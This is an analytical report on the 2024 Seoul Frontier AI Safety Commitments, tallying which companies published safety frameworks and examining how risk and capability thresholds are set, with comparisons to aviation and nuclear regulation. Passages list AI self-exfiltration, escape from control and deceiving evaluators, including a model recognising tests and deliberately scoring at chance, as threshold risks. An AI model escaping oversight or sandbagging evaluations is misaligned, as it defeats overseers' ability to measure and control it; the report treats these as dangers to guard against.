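# Thresholds for intolerable AI risk after the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

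## What did AI companies promise in Seoul, and which of them delivered?

Sixteen AI companies made voluntary promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to the British and South Korean governments at the AI Seoul Summit of 21–22 May 2024. Four more companies had joined by February 2025. They promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how each company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models, and to set thresholds at which such a risk becomes intolerable. Their deadline was the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025.

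The severe risks at issue are large-scale harms to the public. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the usual examples: terrorists who acquire biological weapons with a model's help, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. The paper also explains that thresholds matter because a company that releases a model necessarily accepts some chance of harm, yet in mid-2024 no company appeared to have a clear limit on how likely or how severe a harm it would accept. In the Seoul Commitments, companies promised to set limits in advance and in public.

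Most of the companies that published a framework set their thresholds by describing dangerous things a model might be able to do. Two, xAI and the coding start-up Magic, relied on test scores. None of the frameworks that outside researchers assessed in 2025 gave a probability of catastrophe that the company would accept. The central question about the pledge is how much of that omission is due to immature science and how much to the companies' own choices.

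The Seoul meeting followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. In Seoul, the governments of 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### What the companies signed

The pledge has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, which cover managing risk, accountability and transparency. Paragraph II contains the promise about thresholds, and there is more in it than the phrase about intolerable risk that most summaries repeat. In the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves (AGORA is an online archive of AI policy documents), each signatory undertakes to:

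1. set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable";
2. assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and monitor how close it is to a breach;
3. define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate";
4. align them with relevant international agreements to which its home government is a party;
5. explain how it decided on the thresholds;
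6. give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

The definitions at the end of the text add a seventh test: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

Some of these tests are easier for an outsider to apply than others. Anyone with a copy of a company's framework can see whether it contains a threshold, an explanation and an example. Monitoring is harder to check, because it depends on the company reporting its test results. The promise about trusted actors is harder still, because the pledge doesn't define a trusted actor and "as appropriate" lets the company decide when to consult its government. Paragraph VIII partly makes up for this, since signatories also promise to explain "how, if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and frameworks. But "if at all" means a company could say that outsiders take no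 part and still meet the commitment.

In Paragraph IV, signatories promise to set out explicit processes for handling a model whose risks meet or exceed the threshold, and to continue developing and deploying it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. This commitment covers development as well as release, so a company could in principle have to abandon a model it had already paid to train. However, the company itself assesses whether the risk would stay below the threshold.

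The signatories left themselves free to define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. The commitments do not require a company to state a probability, so a framework without numbers can satisfy them as long as someone could still tell when a model had crossed the threshold.

Two further clauses loosen the promise. In the preamble, the companies cite "the evolving state of the science" and reserve the right to change their approach to all eight paragraphs, provided they publicly announce and explain any change. This covers relaxing a threshold as well as tightening it, so a company that raises its threshold and publicly explains why has stayed within the terms. Paragraph VII lets companies withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial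 information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments.

The pledge contains no penalty and names no body to judge compliance. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* report, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt models that present extreme risks but expected that regulation would have to accompany it. Four major developers had already agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but three had yet to provide access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

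### The vocabulary of intolerable risk

Writers on AI risk use a handful of terms loosely, and much of the argument over the Seoul thresholds depends on keeping them apart. One example can carry all of them. Imagine a model that can coach a person with a little university biology through making a known pathogen. The harm to prevent is an attack that kills 1,000 people. (All the figures that follow are invented.)

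*Severity* is how bad the harm would be, here 1,000 deaths, though it could also be measured in money or injuries. *Likelihood* is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period. Suppose that releasing the model without safeguards would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of such an attack.

*Risk* is the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity, a definition Koessler and colleagues take from international standards. A common shortcut is to multiply the two, so a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of 1,000 deaths counts as one expected death a year. But a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same product, and few people would treat the two dangers alike, so a careful statement of risk keeps both numbers.

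A *capability threshold* describes something a model can do. In the example, it might read: "the model can guide a person with basic biology training to a working sample of a known pathogen." The company can test for this, for instance by giving volunteers the model and watching how far they get with harmless stand-in tasks. But the threshold doesn't specify how likely an attack is, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out, their skills and equipment, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk for this reason, though they grant that it is much easier to measure.

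A *risk threshold* is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. The company in the example might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000. Without safeguards, the model would be ten times over that limit.

*Risk tolerance* is the most risk a company says it will accept, stated either as a number, such as 1 in 10,000, or in words, such as "low risk". Usage of the term varies. Koessler and colleagues treat it as another name for a risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, also allows a tolerance in words, such as a description of a scenario the company would not accept. The choice between words and numbers matters in practice because nobody can tell whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is above or below "low".

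*Residual risk* is what remains after safeguards. Say the company adds filters that refuse dangerous questions, and that they stop a share *b* of the attacks that would otherwise have happened. The residual risk is then

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times (1-b)$$

a year. If the filters stop 95 attacks in 100, this comes to 1 in 20,000, which is under the limit, and the company may release the model. If they stop only 80 in 100, it comes to 1 in 5,000. The model is still too dangerous, and under paragraph IV the company must improve the filters or keep the model back.

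In the same calculation, the filters just meet the limit when *b* is 0.9, so they must stop at least nine attacks in ten. This requirement is a *safeguard threshold*, the level of protection that a company must demonstrate once a model has reached the capability threshold. A prudent company would require more than 0.9, because the people who test filters may be less persistent than real attackers, and because a blocked attacker may try again.

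Stelling and colleagues hold that a good framework connects these pieces. The company states its tolerance, works out the capability at which a model would exceed it, and then works out the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. A *risk model*, a step-by-step account of how the capability could lead to the harm, links the pieces. In the example, the risk model justifies the starting figure of 1 in 1,000, which is by far the hardest figure to obtain. Koessler and colleagues considered such estimates "still highly unreliable" in 2024.

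A company's name for a threshold may not match the kind of threshold it is. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for levels defined by what a model could do. In the terms used above, those are capability thresholds.

In paragraph IV of the pledge, the companies promise that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". For a risk threshold, this means comparing two quantities, such as a risk of 1 in 20,000 and a threshold of 1 in 10,000. A capability threshold doesn't allow that comparison, because a filter between the user and the model does not make the underlying model less capable. A model that has crossed the threshold stays across it however good the filter is. The company can only judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, and the pledge's only guidance on this is the word "adequately". A company that picks capability thresholds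 therefore decides how much risk is too much when it judges its safeguards, not when it sets the threshold. The signatories permitted themselves this choice, and no agreed standard existed to constrain it. As late as December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic on the first safety framework, which Anthropic published in September 2023. Under the framework, if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. By June 2024, when Koessler and colleagues surveyed the field, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks with the same structure. Companies that wrote their first framework after Seoul had three examples to copy, all of which used capability thresholds.

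### Who published, and when

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which lists the signatories, on 21 May 2024. It has updated the page only once, on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline, to add 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA.

METR counts twelve companies as having published a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues count the same twelve. The table gives the version of each framework on METR's list in December 2025.

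| Signatory | Home | Joined | Safety framework | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | US | May 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 2025 |
| Anthropic | US | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | First version September 2023; version 2.2 May 2025; version 3 replaced it in February 2026 |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By December 2025 |
| G42 | UAE | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By December 2025 |
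| Google | US | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (Google DeepMind) | First version by June 2024 |
| Magic | US | By February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy | By December 2025 |
| Meta | US | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework | By December 2025 |
| Microsoft | US | May 2024 | Frontier Governance Framework | By December 2025 |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework | 2024 |
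| NVIDIA | US | By February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By December 2025 |
| OpenAI | US | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | First version 2023 |
| xAI | US | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework | Final text August 2025 |
| IBM | US | May 2024 | A "similar document", in METR's words | By December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | A "similar document", in METR's words | By December 2025 |
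| 01.AI | China | By February 2025 | None | |
| Inflection AI | US | May 2024 | None | |
| MiniMax | China | By February 2025 | None | |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | None | |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | May 2024 | None | |
| Zhipu AI | China | May 2024 | None | |

Four companies clearly met the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind had one by June 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's to 2024. xAI first issued a draft and was clearly late with its final framework, which it completed in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

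The record is less precise for the remaining seven companies. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with a published or announced framework, and dated over half of the announcements to 2025. If these are the same twelve companies, at least seven of the eight other than the early four produced their frameworks in 2025. The year alone does not show whether they rushed to publish in the six weeks before the Paris deadline or published late, in the ten months after it.

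The pledge probably led more companies to write safety frameworks. Before Seoul, only a few leading developers had them. Within about eighteen months, so did cloud providers, a chip designer, and firms in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Some of these companies might have published frameworks anyway, but the clustering around a date they had all agreed to is unlikely to be a coincidence.

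### The companies without a framework

Six signatories had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues completed their study: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) observes that these include all three Chinese signatories. It adds that the problem is not specifically Chinese, and the list supports this, since Inflection AI is American, Mistral AI is French and the Technology Innovation Institute is Emirati.

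Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, neither signed the Seoul pledge nor published a framework. But in December 2024 both joined Baidu, ByteDance and thirteen others in signing a set of domestic commitments to assess safety before release and continue testing afterwards.

The companies named in the pledge promised to publish a framework by a fixed date, with no exemption for those that fell behind. But the pledge applies only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a company well behind the leaders might argue that it has no such model and nothing to report. That reading is strained, given the lack of an exemption, but it may explain why some smaller firms have not published a framework.

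That argument is hard for Mistral to make now. When it announced its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026, Mistral said the trillion-parameter system ranked among the top five on an independent index of cybersecurity skill. It planned to release the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, by the end of the month. Until then, it was red-teaming the model (having people attack it to find weaknesses) with security firms, vetted partners and state authorities. Red-teaming is one of the good practices that signatories affirmed in Seoul, but it does not replace a threshold, because testers cannot say whether a result is tolerable unless a limit has been set beforehand. Some twenty months after the deadline, Mistral still appears not to have published a threshold.

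The total has not changed in the later literature. In a June 2026 conference paper, Zhang and colleagues relied on METR's December 2025 count of twelve.

### Why the counts differ

Published tallies of the pledge disagree, mostly for two reasons. One is the number of signatories. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives sixteen. The watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) also gives sixteen, although the British government had lengthened the list twelve days before the group issued its verdict on 19 February 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives twenty. Sixteen is correct for the Seoul summit, and twenty is correct for the eve of the Paris summit.

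The counts also differ because the sources treat IBM and Samsung differently. METR leaves both out of its twelve companies but notes that they published similar documents in response to the pledge. Stelling and colleagues name twelve companies that delivered and six that did not, with IBM and Samsung in neither group. Zhang and colleagues write that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour their commitment, which must include IBM and Samsung.

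The share of companies that published a framework depends more on whether IBM and Samsung are counted than on which list is used. Ten of the original sixteen companies (62 per cent) published a framework that METR and SaferAI count, as did twelve of the full twenty (60 per cent). Counting IBM and Samsung as well raises the shares to 75 and 70 per cent.

The dispute over two companies stems from a question the signatories left open: what a document must contain to be a safety framework. A title is a poor guide. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of an earlier set of promises, cites an Inflection AI text called "Our policy on frontier safety", yet SaferAI lists Inflection among the companies that published nothing. Anthropic, by contrast, has two candidate documents, because in December 2025 it added a Frontier Compliance Framework to its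 existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues chose to assess the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

A stricter count would include only companies whose published frameworks contain what paragraphs II and IV promised. METR recorded which elements it found in each of the twelve frameworks, and three of those elements correspond closely to the pledge. Nine frameworks had capability thresholds (all but those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA), nine had conditions for halting deployment (all but Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA), and eight had conditions for halting development (all but Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI). Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

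That is six of twenty signatories, compared with twelve in the usual tally. But the pledge allows other kinds of thresholds, so a framework without a capability threshold does not necessarily breach it, and METR warns that it may have overlooked an element or that a company may keep it in a separate document. Paragraph IV refers to a commitment not to "develop or deploy", and a company could claim that halting deployment alone is enough. The count also predates Anthropic's February 2026 revision. Zhang and colleagues report that this revision dropped the company's commitment to pause development when safety measures are inadequate, which would take Anthropic off the list of six.

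## How do other industries fix an intolerable level of risk, and how could AI developers?

The Seoul pledge left each company to decide how much risk is too much. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators make that decision for manufacturers and have published figures. An AI developer can't simply copy those figures, but how regulators arrived at them shows what a developer would need to set its own.

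### Airliners: one in a billion per flight hour

US regulations require that any airliner system failure that would normally destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", and that no single fault be able to cause it. The regulations don't define that phrase numerically. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for manufacturers from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), equates it with a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per hour of flight. Less severe failures may happen more often.

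| Severity | Typical effect on the people aboard | Highest permitted probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

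A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A failure at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would have about a 9 per cent chance of ever happening in that fleet. This fits the FAA's verbal definition, which is a failure that nobody expects to see in the whole working life of all aircraft of the type.

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the probability of a severe accident to be about one in a million per flight hour, and roughly estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave them a budget of one in 10 million for all system faults together. Adding up every possible fault proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal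 share:

$$10^{-6}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-9}$$

None of these inputs is precise, and the last is little more than a convenience. The figure has lasted because regulators could see the results in service. The FAA has left it unchanged because it considers the safety achieved in service, with this number and fail-safe design together, still acceptable. A rough limit is much less worrying when regulators can learn from experience that it is wrong.

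Manufacturers also have data for the calculation. They use component failure rates, taken where possible from the service history of the same or similar parts. The FAA adds a list of accepted probabilities for outside events, such as 4 in 100 million flights for a fire in a cargo compartment. The list has no accepted figure for some events, such as air colder than −70 °C, and manufacturers must assume a probability of 1 for these unless they can justify a lower one.

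The FAA still rejects a design calculated to meet the one-in-a-billion limit if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also doesn't require a probability where it thinks nobody can work one out. Evacuations vary too much to model, so it exempts escape equipment from the probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability tests. It considers numerical estimates of crew and maintenance errors infeasible. For complex systems with too many possible states to test, it accepts strict controls on how engineers develop and check them, and the controls get stricter as the possible harm gets worse. An AI model looks more like these exceptions than like hardware such as a hydraulic pump.

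### Nuclear power: a thousandth of everyday risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals for reactors relative to the risks people already face. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in August 2025, describes the two numerical objectives in the agency's 1986 policy. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the first objective would be an annual risk of no more than one in 2 million.

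The Commission chose 0.1 per cent so that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry about it. The limit is easy to calculate because ordinary accidents and cancers are common enough to count, but it is hard to estimate how much risk a reactor adds.

For the first two decades of civilian nuclear power, American regulators had no method for doing that. They assumed pessimistic accidents, required several layers of protection, and did not quantify the risk that remained. The government-sponsored Reactor Safety Study provided the first usable method in October 1975. In May 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged the agency to consider numerical goals, and in 1980 the committee drafted a trial set. The Commission published its own proposal in 1982, revised it after comments from industry and the public,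 and spent two years testing it on past decisions. It adopted the final policy eleven years after the Reactor Safety Study.

The committee's 1980 draft compared nuclear power with its main competitor, coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. The committee proposed an absolute limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount, and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave deaths in a single large accident slightly more weight than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.

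Even the nuclear regulator has switched between numbers and words. In the 1983 version of the policy, the Commission wrote that the chance of a large-scale core melt should normally be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. It dropped this figure from the 1986 statement and wrote instead of "reasonable assurance" that no severe core damage accident would happen at a US plant. In the same statement it proposed, for further staff study, that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year. The NRC notes that the policy was never a regulation. It mainly influenced the analyses that help the agency decide whether existing plants need upgrades.

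In 1983 the Commission excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material from its goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. This exclusion is the part of the policy that matters most for AI, because much of the concern behind the Seoul pledge is about deliberate attacks. The nuclear figures show that a regulator can set a numerical limit on accidents, but they are no precedent for setting one on attacks.

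### Two lines instead of one

British nuclear regulators use two thresholds for the yearly risk of death to a member of the public, according to Koessler and colleagues. They treat a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between the two thresholds, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The approach grew out of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and has since spread to other industries, including shipping and aerospace. The Seoul thresholds correspond to the upper one. A company could add the lower one, so that it would still have to reduce the risk from a model just inside the upper limit. Critics say the British approach is vague and can stifle innovation.

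The risk limits that AI developers could borrow from other industries vary widely. For a single accident that kills 1,000 people, one survey found acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, a 100,000-fold difference between two rich countries with competent regulators. Limits also differ in how quickly the permitted probability falls as the number of deaths rises. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, a tenfold rise in deaths cuts it a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths to 1 in 10 million for one with 100.

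Most regulators seem to have set their risk thresholds by copying other industries or other countries. Some have looked at risks that people accept voluntarily, such as driving. Few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis, and the main exception, in shipping, estimated benefits from company revenue. That would work badly for AI, because revenue doesn't capture the value of benefits such as scientific discoveries. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a political judgement, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy to make it than companies do.

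### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use a risk threshold when risk estimates are poor, but they don't propose a figure for it. A company defines a risk threshold, uses it to help set capability thresholds, and then makes its decisions mainly by the capability thresholds.

A company setting a risk threshold has to choose a probability and say which harms count, over what period and in what places. A 12-month period would suit the business cycle but miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build. The company must also decide whether to set one limit for all harms or a separate limit for each. US regulators of rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is roughly the same total. To allow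 the same total risk, an AI company with separate thresholds for biological attacks, chemical attacks and cyberattacks would need to make each one stricter than a single limit covering them all.

A risk threshold also needs a baseline. Terrorism and cybercrime exist without AI, so for these harms Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds. They would state that added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. It is less clear whether the baseline should include AI models that are already available, or those that competitors are about to release. If every company included its rivals' future models, each could behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

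After defining the threshold, the company builds risk models to find the capability at which the risk would exceed it. A company can't build a complete set of risk models for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few important scenarios and drawing on near misses, small-scale harm and trends. They observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and seldom how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict.

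After that, the company tests its models against the capability thresholds. It keeps the risk threshold as a backup check, in case a capability threshold is badly placed or out of date. If a risk estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests with outside evaluators.

The argument for risk thresholds is that they address harm directly, whereas a company that relies on capabilities alone may pick the wrong ones. Probabilities of harm also put different dangers on one scale. Without that scale, a company might accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons without noticing, though Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates alone would reveal this, even without a threshold. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to decide later that an inconvenient result is acceptable. A risk threshold also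 leaves a company free to find cheaper or better safeguards, because it specifies the result rather than the method.

AI risk is hard to estimate. Few AI disasters have happened, researchers poorly understand why models fail, and knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Capability tests are much less uncertain, which is the main reason to base decisions on them. Koessler and colleagues also discuss the objection that a general-purpose technology has countless consequences that its maker can neither foresee nor be blamed for. They suggest specifying which effects count, for example by excluding job losses. Another objection is that it is too hard to agree on what a life is worth. They reply that companies already make that judgement implicitly every time they release a model.

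Their worry about motivated reasoning applies to risk estimates as well as limits. A fixed limit stops a company from moving the limit but gives it more reason to shift the estimate, which is easy to do when the estimate is very uncertain. To counter this, they suggest using outside assessors and splitting an attack into stages, with different people estimating each stage without control over the total. But they would also let a company keep a capability threshold that it finds permits too much risk, if the capability is very beneficial or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. Given how unreliable they consider the estimates, a company could nearly always claim the second reason.

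### "Good, not perfect"

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) were less inclined to wait for better estimates. Their paper for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, was published in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. They recommend adopting thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and erring on the side of safety where data is scarce.

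AI developers could build a safety margin into their thresholds. Raman and colleagues would place the threshold where a model *substantially* increases a danger, before the increase becomes severe. They want particular caution with models whose weights a company intends to publish, because it can't withdraw them afterwards. They would also set some thresholds without giving credit for safeguards, since users can get around almost all of them with clever prompts or further training. A second margin, allowing for small increases in danger, keeps thresholds from being too sensitive. If every detectable increase counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason not to look closely.

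The size of an increase depends on the comparison, or *base case*. In a typical uplift study, one group of volunteers plans an attack with a model and the internet, another has only the internet, and experts grade the plans. The internet is a sensible base case for attackers with little training. For skilled attackers, Raman and colleagues suggest comparing the model with textbooks and technical documents that aren't freely available online. They say comparisons with other companies' models can be informative, but warn against relying on them. If a new model is acceptable whenever it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release raises the baseline for the next, and the total danger can grow without limit even though no single increase looks large.

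A study on volunteers also produces an uncertain estimate, so the company must decide whether to compare the average or the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold. Suppose (with invented figures) that the threshold is an uplift of 25 percentage points, and that a study measures an average of 15 points with a confidence interval from 2 to 28. The model passes if only the average must be below the threshold, but fails if the upper end must be too. Raman and colleagues list both tests as options, but add that an interval overlapping the threshold should lead to more work with a larger sample. Four times as many volunteers would roughly halve the width of the interval. If the average stayed at 15, the new interval would run from about 8.5 to 21.5, and the model would pass both tests.

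The upper-end test seems better suited to AI companies because uncertainty makes it harder to pass, which gives them a reason to collect more data. The average test gives them no such reason, since a small, noisy study can pass it just as well as a larger one. The NRC chose averages for its safety goals, but it also asked its staff to examine the uncertainties and kept several independent layers of protection around the reactor.

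Raman and colleagues recommend limits for eight kinds of risk, shown here in condensed form.

| Risk | A model is past the limit if it... |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources |
| Cyber operations | can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes new targets |
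| Autonomy | can copy itself or escape with its own weights, does open-ended work critical to improving AI models, greatly speeds up sensitive research, or can help develop offensive autonomous weapons |
| Persuasion and manipulation | enables fraud that outpaces current methods, or produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
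| Toxic content | produces illegal material on request, or has strong links to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
| Discrimination | exceeds accepted industry standards for bias and causes substantially unequal outcomes |
| Economic disruption | can displace so many jobs, without adequate mitigation, that large groups are left destitute |

Nearly all of these limits are stated in words, not numbers, and much depends on how "substantially" is interpreted. Raman and colleagues expect whoever adopts the limits to add a risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood, and they give sample wording with the percentages left as *x*, *y* and *z*. In separate case studies, they give numbers for two of the risks.

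For weapons, a model is past the limit if it raises an attacker's chance of success at any stage of an attack, or the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, by at least 25 percentage points. For other kinds of test, the limit can instead be closing half the gap between a novice and an expert, provided this amounts to at least 10 points. If novices score 20 and experts 80, the limit is a score of 50. For deception, a model reaches the limit if it can tell a test from real use at least 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Raman and colleagues have little confidence in this last figure, with good reason, since a model that recognised the test could deliberately answer at random and score 50.

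These numbers measure how well a model, or a person using it, performs a task, and aren't derived from an acceptable number of deaths or chance of catastrophe. The 25-point figure roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic had already used in its own testing. Raman and colleagues explicitly decline to draw red lines for intolerable outcomes, and they argue that industry alone should not decide how much risk is tolerable. They cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

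### How one uncertain number moves the threshold

The procedure that Koessler and colleagues recommend is easiest to judge through an example, here with invented figures. Suppose that, without AI, people make two attempts a year at a mass-casualty attack, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years. A company, or preferably a regulator, decides that AI may add at most 0.001 expected successful attacks a year.

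Write *n* for the number of attempts a year, *p* for the chance that each succeeds without AI, *T* for the tolerance, and *f* for the factor by which the model multiplies the chance of success. The added risk is *np*(*f* − 1), and keeping it within the tolerance means that

$$f \le 1+\frac{T}{np}$$

With two attempts a year, this gives 1 + 0.001/0.002 = 1.5. The company can now turn the tolerance into a capability threshold: the model must not raise an attacker's chance of success by more than half, so a 0.1 per cent chance can rise to at most 0.15 per cent.

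But the true number of attempts may not be two, because many plots never come to light and the count depends on what qualifies as an attempt. The table shows how the result changes if the number is ten times lower or higher, with everything else the same.

| Attempts a year | Expected successes a year without AI | Largest permitted factor | Permitted chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
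| 0.2 | 0.0002 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.105% |

All three rows use the same tolerance, but the capability threshold ranges from a sixfold increase to a 5 per cent increase. A model that makes attackers three times as likely to succeed is well within the limit in the top row and far beyond it in the bottom row. No study with a few dozen volunteers could detect a 5 per cent increase in such a small probability, so the company in the bottom row could not test whether its model had crossed the threshold. Uncertainty on this scale is realistic. Raman and colleagues cite an estimate of one pandemic from an accidental laboratory release every 560 to 13,000 years, and other researchers heavily contested even that range.

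The example has so far assumed that AI makes attackers more capable without increasing their number. If easy access to expert help encouraged more people to try, raising attempts from two a year to 2.5, the permitted factor would fall from 1.5 to 1.2. If attempts rose to three a year, the extra attempts alone would use up the whole tolerance, and the model could not be allowed to help attackers at all.

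By the same arithmetic, a fixed limit such as 25 percentage points doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of risk. Suppose an attack has several stages, all of which must succeed, and the model helps with only one. If attackers already succeed at that stage half the time, 25 more points raise their success rate there to 75 per cent and multiply the overall chance of success by 1.5. With two attempts a year, the added risk exactly equals the tolerance. If they succeed at that stage only 10 per cent of the time, 25 more points raise the rate to 35 per cent and multiply the overall chance by 3.5. The added risk is then 0.005 a year, five times the tolerance.

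Uncertainty about the number of attempts also makes it unclear how strong safeguards must be. If a model raises the chance of success by a factor of 1.5 and there are two attempts a year, it needs no safeguards to stay within the tolerance. With 20 attempts a year, the same model adds 0.01 expected successes a year, and safeguards must remove 90 per cent of the added risk. A cautious company could plan for 20 attempts, in the spirit of the FAA's rule for events of unknown frequency, but it would then hold back or restrict models that might be harmless. A company can measure how much its model helps volunteers, but it needs government intelligence to estimate the number of attackers.

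## What do the thresholds written in words commit a company to?

Most companies that published a framework describe in words what a dangerous model could do, and promise a response, usually stronger safeguards, once a model can do it. This way they don't have to estimate the number of attackers. How strongly the promise binds a company depends on whether anyone can tell when a model fits the description.

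Biological and chemical weapons are the best case for comparing the texts, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all cover them.

### Who gets help, how much, and compared with what

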